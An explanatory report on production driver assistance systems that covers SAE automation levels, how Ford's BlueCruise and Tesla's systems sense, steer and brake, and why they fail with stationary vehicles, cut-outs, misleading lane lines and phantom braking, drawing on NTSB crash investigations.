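# Driver assistance systems in production cars: how they fail and what their human supervisors need

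## What do driver assistance systems do, and what is left to the driver?

A driver assistance system is any feature of a car that warns the driver or controls part of the driving. The industry calls these features ADAS, short for advanced driver assistance systems. They range from a lamp that lights up when another car is in the blind spot, to brakes that come on by themselves just before a collision, to software that steers and holds the speed on a motorway for an hour at a time. In 2015 only a minority of new cars in the United States had any one of these features, but by 2023 most had several.

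The most capable systems available to ordinary buyers do nearly all the physical work of driving on suitable roads. The person in the driver's seat is still responsible, and has to watch both the road and the system and take over when the system goes wrong. Engineers call this partial automation, and the person's part in it is supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars under partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, killing three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), both Ford drivers were probably distracted and relied too heavily on the automation, and one had also been drinking.

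### Brief interventions and continuous driving

Car makers and US regulators use the vocabulary of SAE International, an engineering society. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "driving automation" for features that perform part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. The term excludes features that intervene only momentarily when there is danger, even if they act automatically, because they do not change the driver's role.

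Forward collision warning, one of these momentary features, detects a likely collision with a vehicle ahead and alerts the driver. Ford's version uses a chime and a display on the instrument panel. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Lane departure warning alerts the driver when the car nears or crosses a lane marking. A driver may never notice these features on an uneventful trip.

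Continuous features work the whole time they are on. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Some versions can also stop the car and set off again. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. It is easy to confuse with lane keeping assistance, which only briefly nudges the steering when the car gets close to the line. Adaptive cruise control and lane centring used together amount to partial automation, in which the driver no longer needs to steer or use the pedals in ordinary traffic.

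Most cars with partial automation also have the momentary features, but the two do not always operate together. The NTSB found that a driver of a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E could switch off automatic emergency braking and still have BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, steer and control the car's speed. Ford's manual for the car warns that adaptive cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

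### The SAE levels

SAE grades driving automation from 0 to 5, according to what the system does and what it leaves to the human.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Emergency braking, blind spot warning |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Adaptive cruise control or lane centring |
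| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Both at the same time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System, but a person must take over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System, within set limits | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System, everywhere and in all conditions | None in ordinary use |

The level applies to whichever feature is on at the time, not to the car itself, though people often speak of "a Level 2 car". A Mach-E is at Level 0 when its owner drives it by hand, at Level 1 with adaptive cruise control on, and at Level 2 when lane centring is also on. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the human, whatever the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Similarly,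 a Level 2 system does not become a Level 4 system when the person behind the wheel falls asleep.

Level 2 and Level 3 systems differ in who has to watch the road, not in how much the system can handle. A traffic jam chauffeur, SAE's example for Level 3, is useful only in slow queues. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles city junctions and roundabouts, but TechSpot noted that it remains at Level 2 and that the driver is responsible at all times.

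According to SAE's chart for the general public (2022), at Levels 0 to 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, more simply counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. At Level 3, while the system is within its limits, it monitors the road, and the person may look elsewhere but must remain ready to drive again. SAE calls this person the fallback-ready user.

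At Level 3, returning to human driving depends on a takeover request, a signal from the car telling the driver to take control. The line between Levels 3 and 4 is a little less clear in practice than in the table. The trade magazine Assembly reported that SAE's 2021 revision allows for some Level 3 systems that can bring the car to safety without the human, and for some Level 4 systems that alert people on board.

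Level 2 cars also issue takeover requests, for instance when the camera loses the lane markings, but the driver cannot wait for a request or take its absence as evidence that all is well. Under the NTSB's description of Level 2, the driver is responsible for detecting both hazards and failures of the automation, including failures the system has not detected.

### Four steps of supervision

The supervising driver has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. A car under partial automation at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second. If a broken-down vehicle is standing in its lane 250 metres ahead, the driver has about eight seconds before impact and must complete all four steps early enough for the brakes to work.

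- **Notice.** The driver has to see the stopped vehicle, and also see that their own car is not slowing down.
- **Understand.** The driver has to work out why. The system may have detected the obstacle and be about to brake, or it may have missed it altogether. From the driver's seat the two can look the same for several seconds.
- **Decide.** Braking, steering into the next lane and giving the system another moment are all possible, and the last of these uses up time that the other two need.
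- **Act.** A foot has to find the pedal and the hands have to find the wheel, and the driver must then brake or steer hard enough.

Someone driving by hand goes through much the same steps, but the second is easier because they know the car will not slow down unless they slow it. A supervisor has to judge the software as well as the road, and the better the software usually performs, the more reasonable it seems to give it that extra moment.

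Separating the steps is useful because most remedies help with one step more than the others. A driver monitoring system, usually a camera that checks where the driver is looking, helps mainly with noticing. It cannot detect whether a driver who is watching the road has understood that the car is not going to stop. At Level 3 the system handles the first step, noticing, and the driver starts at the second, possibly after some minutes of doing something else. The four steps also describe the work of a safety operator, a person trained and employed to supervise a self-driving vehicle during testing or early service.

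### Operating conditions

Carmakers design each driver assistance system for particular roads, speeds, weather and light. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. They can be specific to a single mode. The 2022 Mach-E with BlueCruise, for example, has two modes with different limits.

The hands-free mode works only on what Ford calls Blue Zones. These are limited-access highways (roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps) for which the car has a detailed map and which meet Ford's criteria for lane width and curvature. The mode's top speed is 80 mph. The hands-required mode is not restricted by road type and works up to 113 mph. Both modes need visible markings on each side of the lane, a car that is already centred, and a driver who is looking at the road ahead. If a driver in the hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph with the pedal, the system automatically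 switches to the hands-required mode, and the driver must put their hands on the wheel.

The car checks those limits but not all the others. For example, a work zone does not by itself end hands-free driving, although closed or narrowed lanes usually will. Ford's manual warns that the collision warning and braking functions have limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night, and no sensor alerts the driver that such a vehicle is ahead. Supervising the system therefore includes knowing where to trust it, which most drivers would have to learn from a manual they may not read. Waymo's driverless taxis, which TechSpot gives as a contrasting Level 4 example, run only within mapped areas, and the passenger has no limits to remember.

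### What is on sale in late 2026

In the United States the main choice is between systems for highways and Tesla's system for nearly all roads. Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are the best-known hands-free highway systems. They follow the lane, keep pace with traffic and pass slower cars, but they do not handle interchanges, merges and splits, according to Levin's *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*. After a free trial, BlueCruise costs $49.99 a month or a one-time $2,495. Owners who do not pay keep adaptive cruise control and lane centring but must keep their hands on the wheel.

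Tesla's page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a system with a much wider scope, one that changes lanes, turns at junctions, negotiates roundabouts, works on "any type of roadway" and can be engaged at any speed below 85 mph. The page also states repeatedly that the driver must supervise and that the car is not autonomous. The wider scope gives the driver more to supervise, because driving through a city requires looking out for pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic, which are rare on limited-access highways.

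| Kind of system | Example | What it does and where | What the driver does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only (Level 1) | Tesla Traffic-Aware Cruise Control | Matches the speed of the car in front | Steers and watches the road | Electrek (2026) |
| Hands-on (Level 2) | Ford BlueCruise, hands-required mode | Steers and controls speed on any type of road with suitable lanes and markings | Keeps hands on the wheel and eyes on the road | NTSB |
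| Hands-free, highways (Level 2) | Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise | Follows lanes and passes slower cars | Watches the road, hands free | Levin |
| Most roads (Level 2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Follows a route through streets, junctions and highways | Supervises throughout | Tesla |

For nearly seven years every new Tesla also came with Autopilot, an intermediate system that combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Tesla withdrew it in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and new cars there now have only the cruise control as standard (Electrek, 2026). Even a buyer who wants only lane centring has to subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which costs $99 a month and has the widest operating conditions of any system on the market. In March 2026, however, the United Arab Emirates version of Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* page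 still listed Autopilot as standard.

Regulators have objected to Tesla's names for its systems. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had used both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla then avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. It had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". Germany's transport ministry made a similar complaint, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that the product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Tesla still promises on its German page that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision. The name of Ford's system is less of a problem,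 but the system divides the work between car and driver in the same way. Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but they remain liable, according to *Ford Blue Cruise* in the German trade magazine Autohaus.

Other carmakers are extending their systems towards the scope of Tesla's. Ford's second-generation BlueCruise, due in autumn 2027 on an electric pickup called the Fathom, should drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, and Ford plans door-to-door driving some years later. *The price is really the point* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that every Fathom will carry the hardware, including the $28,350 base model, but the software will cost extra. Levin's market survey, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, lists an urban system from Mercedes-Benz next spring and systems from BMW and Rivian during 2027. The industry has begun to call such products "Level 2++", but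 SAE has no such level, and the driver has the same duties as at Level 2.

### How many cars have them

The best count for the United States comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers share data with the federal road safety regulator. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) covers nine large makers with about 80% of the market. Of their model-year 2023 cars, 94% had automatic emergency braking, 68% had adaptive cruise control and 54% had lane centring. In model year 2015 the figures were 4%, 5% and 1%. PARTS credits much of the rise in emergency braking to the industry's voluntary 2016 agreement with regulators and insurers.

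Only 34% of the 2023 cars had adaptive cruise control and lane centring working together as partial automation, but the yearly counts of such cars add up to about 10.4 million for model years 2017 to 2023. The national total is higher, because Tesla is not among the nine makers and the 2023 count stops at the end of July. The makers decided which cars met the definitions, and PARTS set no performance standard, so two cars counted as having the same system may differ considerably in what they can do.

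These figures count installed equipment, which an owner may never switch on. The only figures on use are scattered ones from carmakers. Ford's figure is one billion hands-free miles driven with BlueCruise between its launch in 2021 and autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

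## How does the car see the road, steer and brake?

A car under partial automation repeats the same steps many times a second. Its sensors scan the surroundings. Software picks out vehicles and lane markings, tracks them from one moment to the next, selects the vehicle directly ahead and plans a speed and a path. The car then sends commands to the motor, brakes and steering. Errors in early steps carry through to later ones. If the camera software places a lane line half a metre too far to the left, the car plans the wrong path and steers accurately along it.

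The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a good example because the NTSB recovered data from both crashed cars and questioned Ford's staff about the design.

### Camera, radar and lidar

The Mach-E has five radars. A mid-range unit sits in the middle of the front bumper, and four short-range units cover the car's corners. A single camera at the top of the windscreen looks for lane lines and objects ahead. The car also has satellite positioning, a detailed road map from an outside supplier, a sensor for the force the driver puts on the steering wheel, and a second camera that points at the driver.

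A radar measures the distance to an object by sending out radio waves and timing their echoes. It measures how fast the object is approaching or receding from the shift in the echo's frequency. Neither measurement needs daylight. Radar is much worse at telling one kind of object from another, because a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge support all return echoes typical of a stationary object. The NTSB counts false detection of static objects among radar's main weaknesses.

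A camera can detect painted lines and speed limit signs and distinguish a lorry from a bridge. However, a single camera does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it from clues such as a vehicle's size in the image and how fast that size grows. A car 150 metres away spans about 0.7 of a degree, slightly more than the full Moon, so small errors in the image become large errors in distance. Darkness and low sun make the job harder.

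Lidar works like radar but uses pulses of laser light. It measures distance and shape very accurately, day or night, although fog and spray absorb or scatter the light. The Mach-E has no lidar, so it depends on its camera to identify whatever its radar picks up.

According to Ford's slides in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, a file published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator), adaptive cruise control will not start if dirt covers the front radar. It still works if dirt covers the camera, but is "less capable of tracking in curves and detecting stopped vehicles".

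### From detections to one vehicle ahead

Detection turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. For the camera, a neural network trained on many labelled images usually does this. Tracking then links each list to the next, so that a car 80 metres ahead in one and 79 metres ahead in the next counts as the same car. This lets the software estimate that car's speed, keep track of it when the camera briefly misses it, and discard an echo that appears only once.

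Tracking also records each object's past movement. Ford's software classes a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. A car that brakes to a halt in front of a Mach-E is therefore not classed as stationary. Above 65 mph, however, the cruise control does not slow for a car that was already standing when the sensors first detected it.

Sensor fusion then combines the camera's and the radar's results into one estimate. The radar is better at measuring distance and closing speed, while the camera is better at identifying the type of object and its position across the road. In the Mach-E's crash records, the estimate appears as a short description of the vehicle ahead: its distance, its offset to the left or right, whether it is moving or stationary, and a confidence level. If the software has found nothing within 150 metres, the record reads "no vehicle". At 70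 mph, the car covers that distance in just under five seconds.

The software tracks many objects but has to choose one as the lead vehicle, whose speed and distance will govern the car's own speed. On a straight road this is the nearest vehicle directly ahead. On a bend, a car that looked only straight ahead would pick a vehicle in the wrong lane, so the software has to estimate the shape of the road before it can select a lead vehicle. Even in a gentle motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane shifts sideways by about 5 metres at 100 metres ahead, which is more than the width of a lane, and by 11 metres, or about three lanes, at 150 metres. Ford told the NTSB that the risk of selecting the wrong target rises with distance, and higher speeds require the system to look further ahead.

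### Confidence and time to collision

The Mach-E combines camera and radar data into a fused estimate with a confidence level from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking uses this estimate and requires a confidence level of 5. Forward collision warning has no minimum confidence level, and it can also respond to a moving object that only the radar has detected.

The difference makes sense because a needless chime is a nuisance, while needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash behind the car. Lowering the threshold would cause more false braking and raising it would miss more hazards, so no setting removes both. In the Philadelphia crash, the fusion software registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and the brakes received no request. The camera had reported no threat, and the NTSB concluded that the detection most likely came from the radar alone.

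Confidence in the object is only half of the decision to brake. The other half is urgency, for which the usual measure is time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

Two seconds before the Philadelphia impact, the Mach-E was travelling at 71 mph and had recorded a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, with a time to collision of 7.3 seconds. For a stationary vehicle at the same distance, the time would have been 2.2 seconds. A mistake about whether an object is moving can therefore change the estimated time to collision by a factor of three, even if the distance is correct.

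In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a full set of rules for using this number to decide when to warn the driver and when to brake. They tested openpilot, free software that adds partial automation to existing cars, in a driving simulator, and built an emergency brake for it. The warning comes first, early enough for the driver to have 2.5 seconds to react plus the time needed to stop. The brake then works in three stages, which begin when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, 5.8 and 9.8. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the system applies 90% braking from 7.9 seconds, 95% from 5.2 seconds and full braking from 3.1 seconds.

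Such early braking suits a simulation, where a needless stop does no harm. At 30 m/s, a stationary car 7.9 seconds ahead is 237 metres away, well beyond the 150 metres covered by the Mach-E's record. Ford's manual instead gives speed ranges for emergency braking, which works above 3 mph, up to the car's top speed for vehicles ahead but only to 50 mph for pedestrians and cyclists.

### How cruise control keeps the gap

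Adaptive cruise control deals with ordinary traffic long before any of these emergency thresholds. Its textbook form has two equations, which *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (2021) applies to production cars. The first sets the gap that the car should keep:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × own speed

The standstill distance is the space left when both cars have stopped. The time gap makes the distance grow with speed. The second equation sets the acceleration:

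acceleration = k1 × (actual gap − desired gap) + k2 × (speed of vehicle ahead − own speed)

The constants k1 and k2, called gains, determine how strongly the car reacts to each error. When nothing is ahead, the controller responds instead to the difference between the car's speed and the speed the driver set.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 60 metres behind another travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph). The standstill distance is 5 metres and the time gap is 1.5 seconds. For illustration, let k1 be 0.1 and k2 be 0.5.

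- The desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 metres, so the car has 10 metres to spare.
- The speed difference is 25 − 30 = −5 m/s.
- The acceleration is 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5 m/s², which is gentle braking.

The car brakes because the gap is closing, even though it is still larger than it needs to be. After one second of braking at that rate, the car's speed is 28.5 m/s, the gap is just under 56 metres, and the equations give a softer braking rate of about 0.95 m/s². The car eventually settles at 25 m/s with a gap of 42.5 metres, where both terms are zero.

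Time gap and time to collision are easy to confuse. At the start of the example, the time to collision is 60 ÷ 5 = 12 seconds. Once the speeds match, the gap is no longer closing, so there is no time to collision, but the time gap is still 1.5 seconds. The time gap is how long the car would take to hit the car ahead if that car suddenly stopped and it kept its speed.

Most adaptive cruise controls keep a constant time gap to the car ahead, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025). The international standard, ISO 15622, gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and human drivers typically leave between one and two. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), models fitted to test data from production cars had effective time gaps from 0.54 to 2.05 seconds. At 30 m/s, the shortest of these adds only 16 metres to the standstill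 distance. A Ford driver can choose among several gap settings with a button on the steering wheel, and a longer gap leaves more time to notice a problem.

Real controllers differ from the textbook version in ways that a driver can feel. In early versions of openpilot, the desired gap depended on the speed of the vehicle ahead rather than the car's own speed (*Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control*, 2021). That change alone would reduce the first braking command in the example above from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s². Later versions use predictive control, which plans a series of speeds over the next few seconds instead of reacting only to the present gap.

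### The limits of cruise control braking

The textbook law also shows why cruise control cannot replace emergency braking. If the vehicle ahead is stationary and 100 metres away, with everything else as before, the equations give 0.1 × 50 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 m/s², roughly the hardest braking that tyres can manage on a dry road. Cruise controls normally brake far more gently. Chen and colleagues kept openpilot's commands between +2 and −3.5 m/s², following the limits in its own safety checks, which block any command outside them.

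A car braking at 3.5 m/s² needs about 129 metres to stop from 30 m/s (about 67 mph). With only 100 metres available, it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 32 mph, even if it detected the vehicle perfectly and braked at once.

When the cruise control in Ford's Mach-E calculates that its maximum braking will not be enough, it sounds a warning and flashes a message while it continues to brake. The driver should then take over, and emergency braking may follow if the driver does not. The car can give this warning only if it has detected the obstacle.

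### How lane centring steers

Lane centring relies mainly on the camera. The software finds the lines on each side of the lane, fits a smooth curve to each and calculates a path midway between them. It then measures how far the car is to one side of that path, whether the car is pointing along the path or across it, and how sharply the path bends ahead. It uses these measurements to calculate a steering command, and an electric motor applies the torque, or turning force, that steers the wheels. Ford (2021) describes the result in its Mach-E quick guide as "continuous assistance steering torque input toward the lane center".

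Engineers express the sharpness of a bend as curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius. The sideways acceleration occupants feel is the speed squared times the curvature. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 500 metres produces 1.8 m/s², and one with a radius of 250 metres produces 3.6 m/s². A system limited to 3 m/s² could therefore follow the first bend but not the second, unless the car slowed down. According to NHTSA's file, Ford measured the sideways acceleration its lane centring produced across a range of speeds when it sought approval under the international steering rules.

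The steering motor also has a torque limit. The limit is a safety feature, because it means the driver can always overpower the motor, but the car may run wide in a bend while lane centring is still on. In the Mach-E owner's manual, Ford (2021) warns that the steering assistance is limited and "may not be sufficient for all driving situations".

BlueCruise's hands-free and hands-on modes share this machinery. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles have some form of partial automation, and that most of them have only the hands-on system (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, NHTSA, 2025). BlueCruise adds a driver-facing camera, which monitors the driver in both modes. Only the hands-free mode also depends on the car's position on the map.

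### Maps and speed limits

WardsAuto reported that Ford's map for hands-free driving covers 130,000 miles of divided highways in North America. The map includes fixed features such as road geometry, overpasses and traffic signs, but not traffic, so it cannot help the car detect a vehicle that has broken down in its lane.

The map also contributes to an optional function that Ford calls Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the set speed to the speed limit. The forward camera reads speed limit signs, and the car uses the camera's reading if it differs from the map. The driver can choose a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below the limit, so the car can hold 75 mph hands-free on a highway with a 55 mph limit. With the function off, the driver can set any speed up to the hands-free mode's ceiling of 80 mph. The NTSB listed both the 20 mph tolerance and the freedom to leave the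 function off among the deficiencies of Ford's design.

### How the driver takes back control

A driver can take over from BlueCruise at any time with the pedals, the steering wheel or a button, but the effects differ. The table combines Ford's slides for NHTSA with the NTSB's description.

| Driver's action | What happens at once | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Steers lightly within the lane in hands-free mode | BlueCruise stays on | No change |
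| Steers hard enough to override | BlueCruise goes to standby, without a chime | It comes back by itself when conditions allow |
| Presses the brake | BlueCruise switches off | The driver has to switch it on again |
| Presses the cruise or lane button | BlueCruise switches off | The driver has to switch it on again |
| Presses the accelerator | The car speeds up and cruise control stays on | Cruise control takes over again when the driver releases the pedal |

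Nold (2023), presenting the European version for Ford, described the same division for lane centring, with steering torque overriding it and the brake pedal cancelling it. Similarly, in Tesla's cruise control, the accelerator temporarily overrides the set speed and the brake cancels the system, according to Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*.

The accelerator is the input most likely to mislead drivers, who may press it to close up on the car ahead and assume that the system will still brake if necessary. In the manual for a Cadillac saloon, *2007 sts*, General Motors warned that cruise control would not brake while the driver was using the accelerator to pass. During an override, Ford's display turns the set speed grey and removes the icon for the vehicle ahead, but still shows the symbol for active cruise control. The Mach-E also lets the driver override emergency braking with the accelerator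 or the steering, on the reasonable assumption that someone who is steering or accelerating hard is doing so deliberately. Neither of the two Ford drivers overrode emergency braking before the crashes.

The car can also turn the automation off by itself. Cruise control cancels with a chime if a sensor is blocked, the anti-lock brakes or traction control intervene, or the brakes get too hot. Lane centring works only while cruise control is on, so mud on the front radar stops the automatic steering too, even though the camera can still detect the lane lines.

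### One trained network instead of separate steps

Ford's design is modular. Separate pieces of software handle detection, fusion, planning and control, and each passes a limited set of results to the next. Other developers use an end-to-end approach, in which a neural network goes from camera images to a driving path. They train the network on many recordings of driving until its paths resemble those that good drivers took, rather than writing a rule for each situation. Recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) work this way. Chen and colleagues describe openpilot as end-to-end too, because its network predicts what the system needs for planning directly from the images.

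The argument for end-to-end design is that modules discard information. A planner that receives only a distance, an offset and the label "stationary" cannot use the flashing hazard lights or open door that would lead a human driver to guess that a car has broken down. A network that receives the whole image can in principle learn to use such clues.

The drawback of using a single network to produce the path is that errors become harder to locate. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB could establish that the camera had reported no threat, that the confidence of the fused estimate never rose above 0, and that the emergency braking system received no request as a result. If the car had used a single network, investigators would have had the images and the path, but perhaps no intermediate results to examine.

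In practice the two designs overlap. Modular systems also use neural networks for detection. The NTSB's data show that the Mach-E's camera missed the stopped car, but not why it did. Openpilot's network still produces some values an engineer can inspect, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and the desired curvature. Ordinary software then checks the commands against fixed limits.

A trained network's errors are also harder to predict. The maker of a modular system can state some of its limits in advance, such as a maximum speed or a minimum level of confidence, because engineers wrote them into the software. Engineers find a trained network's limits mainly by testing it. Chen and colleagues ran openpilot on a simulated dry highway in clear morning light and found that, even when nobody tampered with its camera data, it could wait until it was very close to the vehicle ahead before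 braking hard. The cause might be the network's estimate of distance or the planning software that uses it.

Written rules help the supervising driver only if the maker passes them on, and Ford's manual leaves some out. The maker of an end-to-end system has no complete list to pass on. Retraining can also change where the system performs poorly, so a driver who has learned over several months which junctions the car handles badly may have to learn again after a software update.

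## In which situations do these systems fail, and why?

Most failures of driver assistance systems involve no broken part. The radar, camera and software work as intended, but the car still drives towards a stopped lorry or a row of cones because its makers did not equip it for that situation. The international standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of risk, while ISO 26262 covers parts that break. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors work but which misses a pedestrian in unusual lighting that its developers did not expect.

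The circumstance that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. The weakness is present on every trip, but the triggering condition may come up only once a year, so a driver learns little about the weakness from months of faultless driving.

### Stopped vehicles at highway speed

On a motorway, an object moving at 60 mph is almost always another vehicle, but a stationary object is far more often a sign or a barrier than a broken-down car. For this reason, when Ford's Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving.

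Ford told the NTSB that it chose this rule to avoid false alarms. The sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and slowing suddenly for them would endanger surrounding traffic. The rule does not apply below 65 mph, but the software must still classify the object as a hazard. The cruise control may also fail to slow for a stationary vehicle during a sudden lane change at any speed.

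Speed matters because a faster car has to identify the obstacle from further away. A cruise control that can brake at up to 3.5 m/s², the limit that Chen and colleagues used for openpilot, needs 58 metres to stop from 45 mph and 140 metres from 70 mph. From 58 metres, a sign mounted 5 metres above the radar is about 5 degrees above the horizontal. From 140 metres it is only 2 degrees above, and where the road climbs it can be straight ahead, where a stopped car would be.

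The 65 mph rule does not apply to automatic emergency braking, which nominally works up to the car's top speed. But Ford's staff told the NTSB that they would not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed and at night, while other vehicles manoeuvre nearby. Both Ford crashes in 2024 happened in roughly those conditions. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule, so a driver who has felt the car slow for a stationary queue at 50 mph has no reason to expect anything different at 70. Ford considers itself no more cautious about false detections than the rest of the industry.

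Systems can also make the opposite mistake. According to The Auto Channel's *New DEKRA Report Finds Advanced Safety Tech Fails in Common Crash Scenarios*, the German testing company DEKRA found that a system can mistake the large, flat back of a lorry for an overhead sign or a bridge, and brake far too late. The article is evidence that this happens, but it gives no test results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

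### Braking for nothing

These systems can also brake for a hazard that does not exist, which drivers call phantom braking. If the car brakes to a stop, a driver following one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, even if both cars brake equally hard.

Real hazards are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly brake for nothing. Some invented numbers make this clear. Take 1,000 cars that each drive 10,000 motorway miles a year. Suppose that each car meets one stopped vehicle in its lane over that distance, and that it passes ten harmless stationary objects every mile. The fleet then meets 1,000 real hazards and 100 million harmless objects. The share of brakings that were necessary is:

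necessary share = (hazards × detection rate) ÷ (hazards × detection rate + harmless objects × false-alarm rate)

The table compares three settings of the threshold for braking.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Hazards missed | Needless brakings | Necessary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Middle | 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 41% |
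| Cautious | 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 600 | 100 | 80% |

The sensitive setting correctly identifies 99% of the hazards and 99.9% of the harmless objects. Even so, about 99 of every 100 emergency stops are needless, and the average driver has 100 needless stops a year, so few people would keep such a system switched on.

The safest setting depends on how well drivers supervise. Suppose one needless braking in 1,000 causes a crash. If drivers handle 95% of the hazards the car misses, the middle setting leads to about 16 crashes a year, the cautious one to 30 and the sensitive one to just over 100. If drivers are distracted and handle only half of the missed hazards, the middle setting leads to 151 crashes, the cautious one to 300 and the sensitive one to 105. The sensitive setting is then the safest, so a carmaker that had assumed attentive drivers would have chosen the wrong one.

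Requiring two sensors to agree partly solves the problem. Suppose the camera and the radar each detect 99% of hazards and each mistake one harmless object in 1,000 for a hazard. If their errors are unrelated, the combined system will mistake only one harmless object in a million for a hazard and still detect 98% of hazards. This is a large improvement on every row of the table.

The improvement disappears when one of the sensors is weak. If the camera recognises only 40% of unlit stopped cars at night, the pair cannot detect more than 40%, however good the radar is. The NTSB notes that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected.

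### When the car ahead swerves away

A stopped vehicle is especially dangerous when another car hides it until the last moment. In what engineers call a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes to avoid the stopped vehicle, leaving it directly in the path of the car behind. In both Ford crashes, a car ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier.

While the car ahead is moving, the software has an easy target with a known speed. In a cut-out, that car leaves the lane, and the software has to start again with an object that it has never registered as moving. The Mach-E's cruise control does not respond to such objects above 65 mph. If the assisted car had been following slower traffic, the cruise control may even speed up, because it accelerates to the set speed whenever it detects a clear lane.

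Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), 50 metres behind another car at the same speed. The car in front swerves when it is 60 metres from a stopped vehicle. If the front car is 5 metres long, the following car is then 115 metres, or 3.8 seconds, from the stopped vehicle. Cruise control that can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² needs 129 metres to stop the car, so the car would hit the stopped vehicle even if braking began at once. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 70 metres left in which to stop, and full braking on a dry road takes about 46 metres.

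The driver's margin depends on the chosen gap. The shortest time gap that researchers have estimated for a production car is 0.54 seconds. With that time gap and a standstill distance of 5 metres, the second car would be 21 metres behind the first and only about 86 metres from the obstacle. The same driver would have 41 metres left after reacting and would hit the obstacle at about 21 mph. A longer gap also helps the driver see past the car ahead.

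Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, includes cut-outs in its 2024 tests of assisted driving. The hidden vehicle appears when the test car is two or three seconds from hitting it. But the NTSB points out that the test car travels at no more than 56 mph and that the hidden vehicle is moving. A car could do well in this test and still have a rule like Ford's, which affects only how the car responds to stationary vehicles when it is travelling at higher speeds. Euro NCAP has not run the test on a Mach-E.

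### Lane lines that mislead the camera

Lane centring steers for the middle of the space between two painted lines, so it can fail when a line has worn away or the lane splits. If a line is missing, the software has to estimate the lane's position or hand the steering back to the driver. At a split, both lines may be clear and still misdirect the car. Suppose the left line continues along the motorway while the right line curves off towards an exit. When the lines are two lane widths apart, the midpoint between them is where the two roads divide, and the end of a barrier often stands just beyond it. A system that only held the midpoint would steer for the barrier. Designers therefore have to make the software detect that the lane has become too wide and follow one line only.

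Road works pose a different problem because the old lane markings often remain visible beside the temporary ones. A system that returns control to the driver when a lane is closed or narrowed, as the Mach-E's usually does, must first detect the change.

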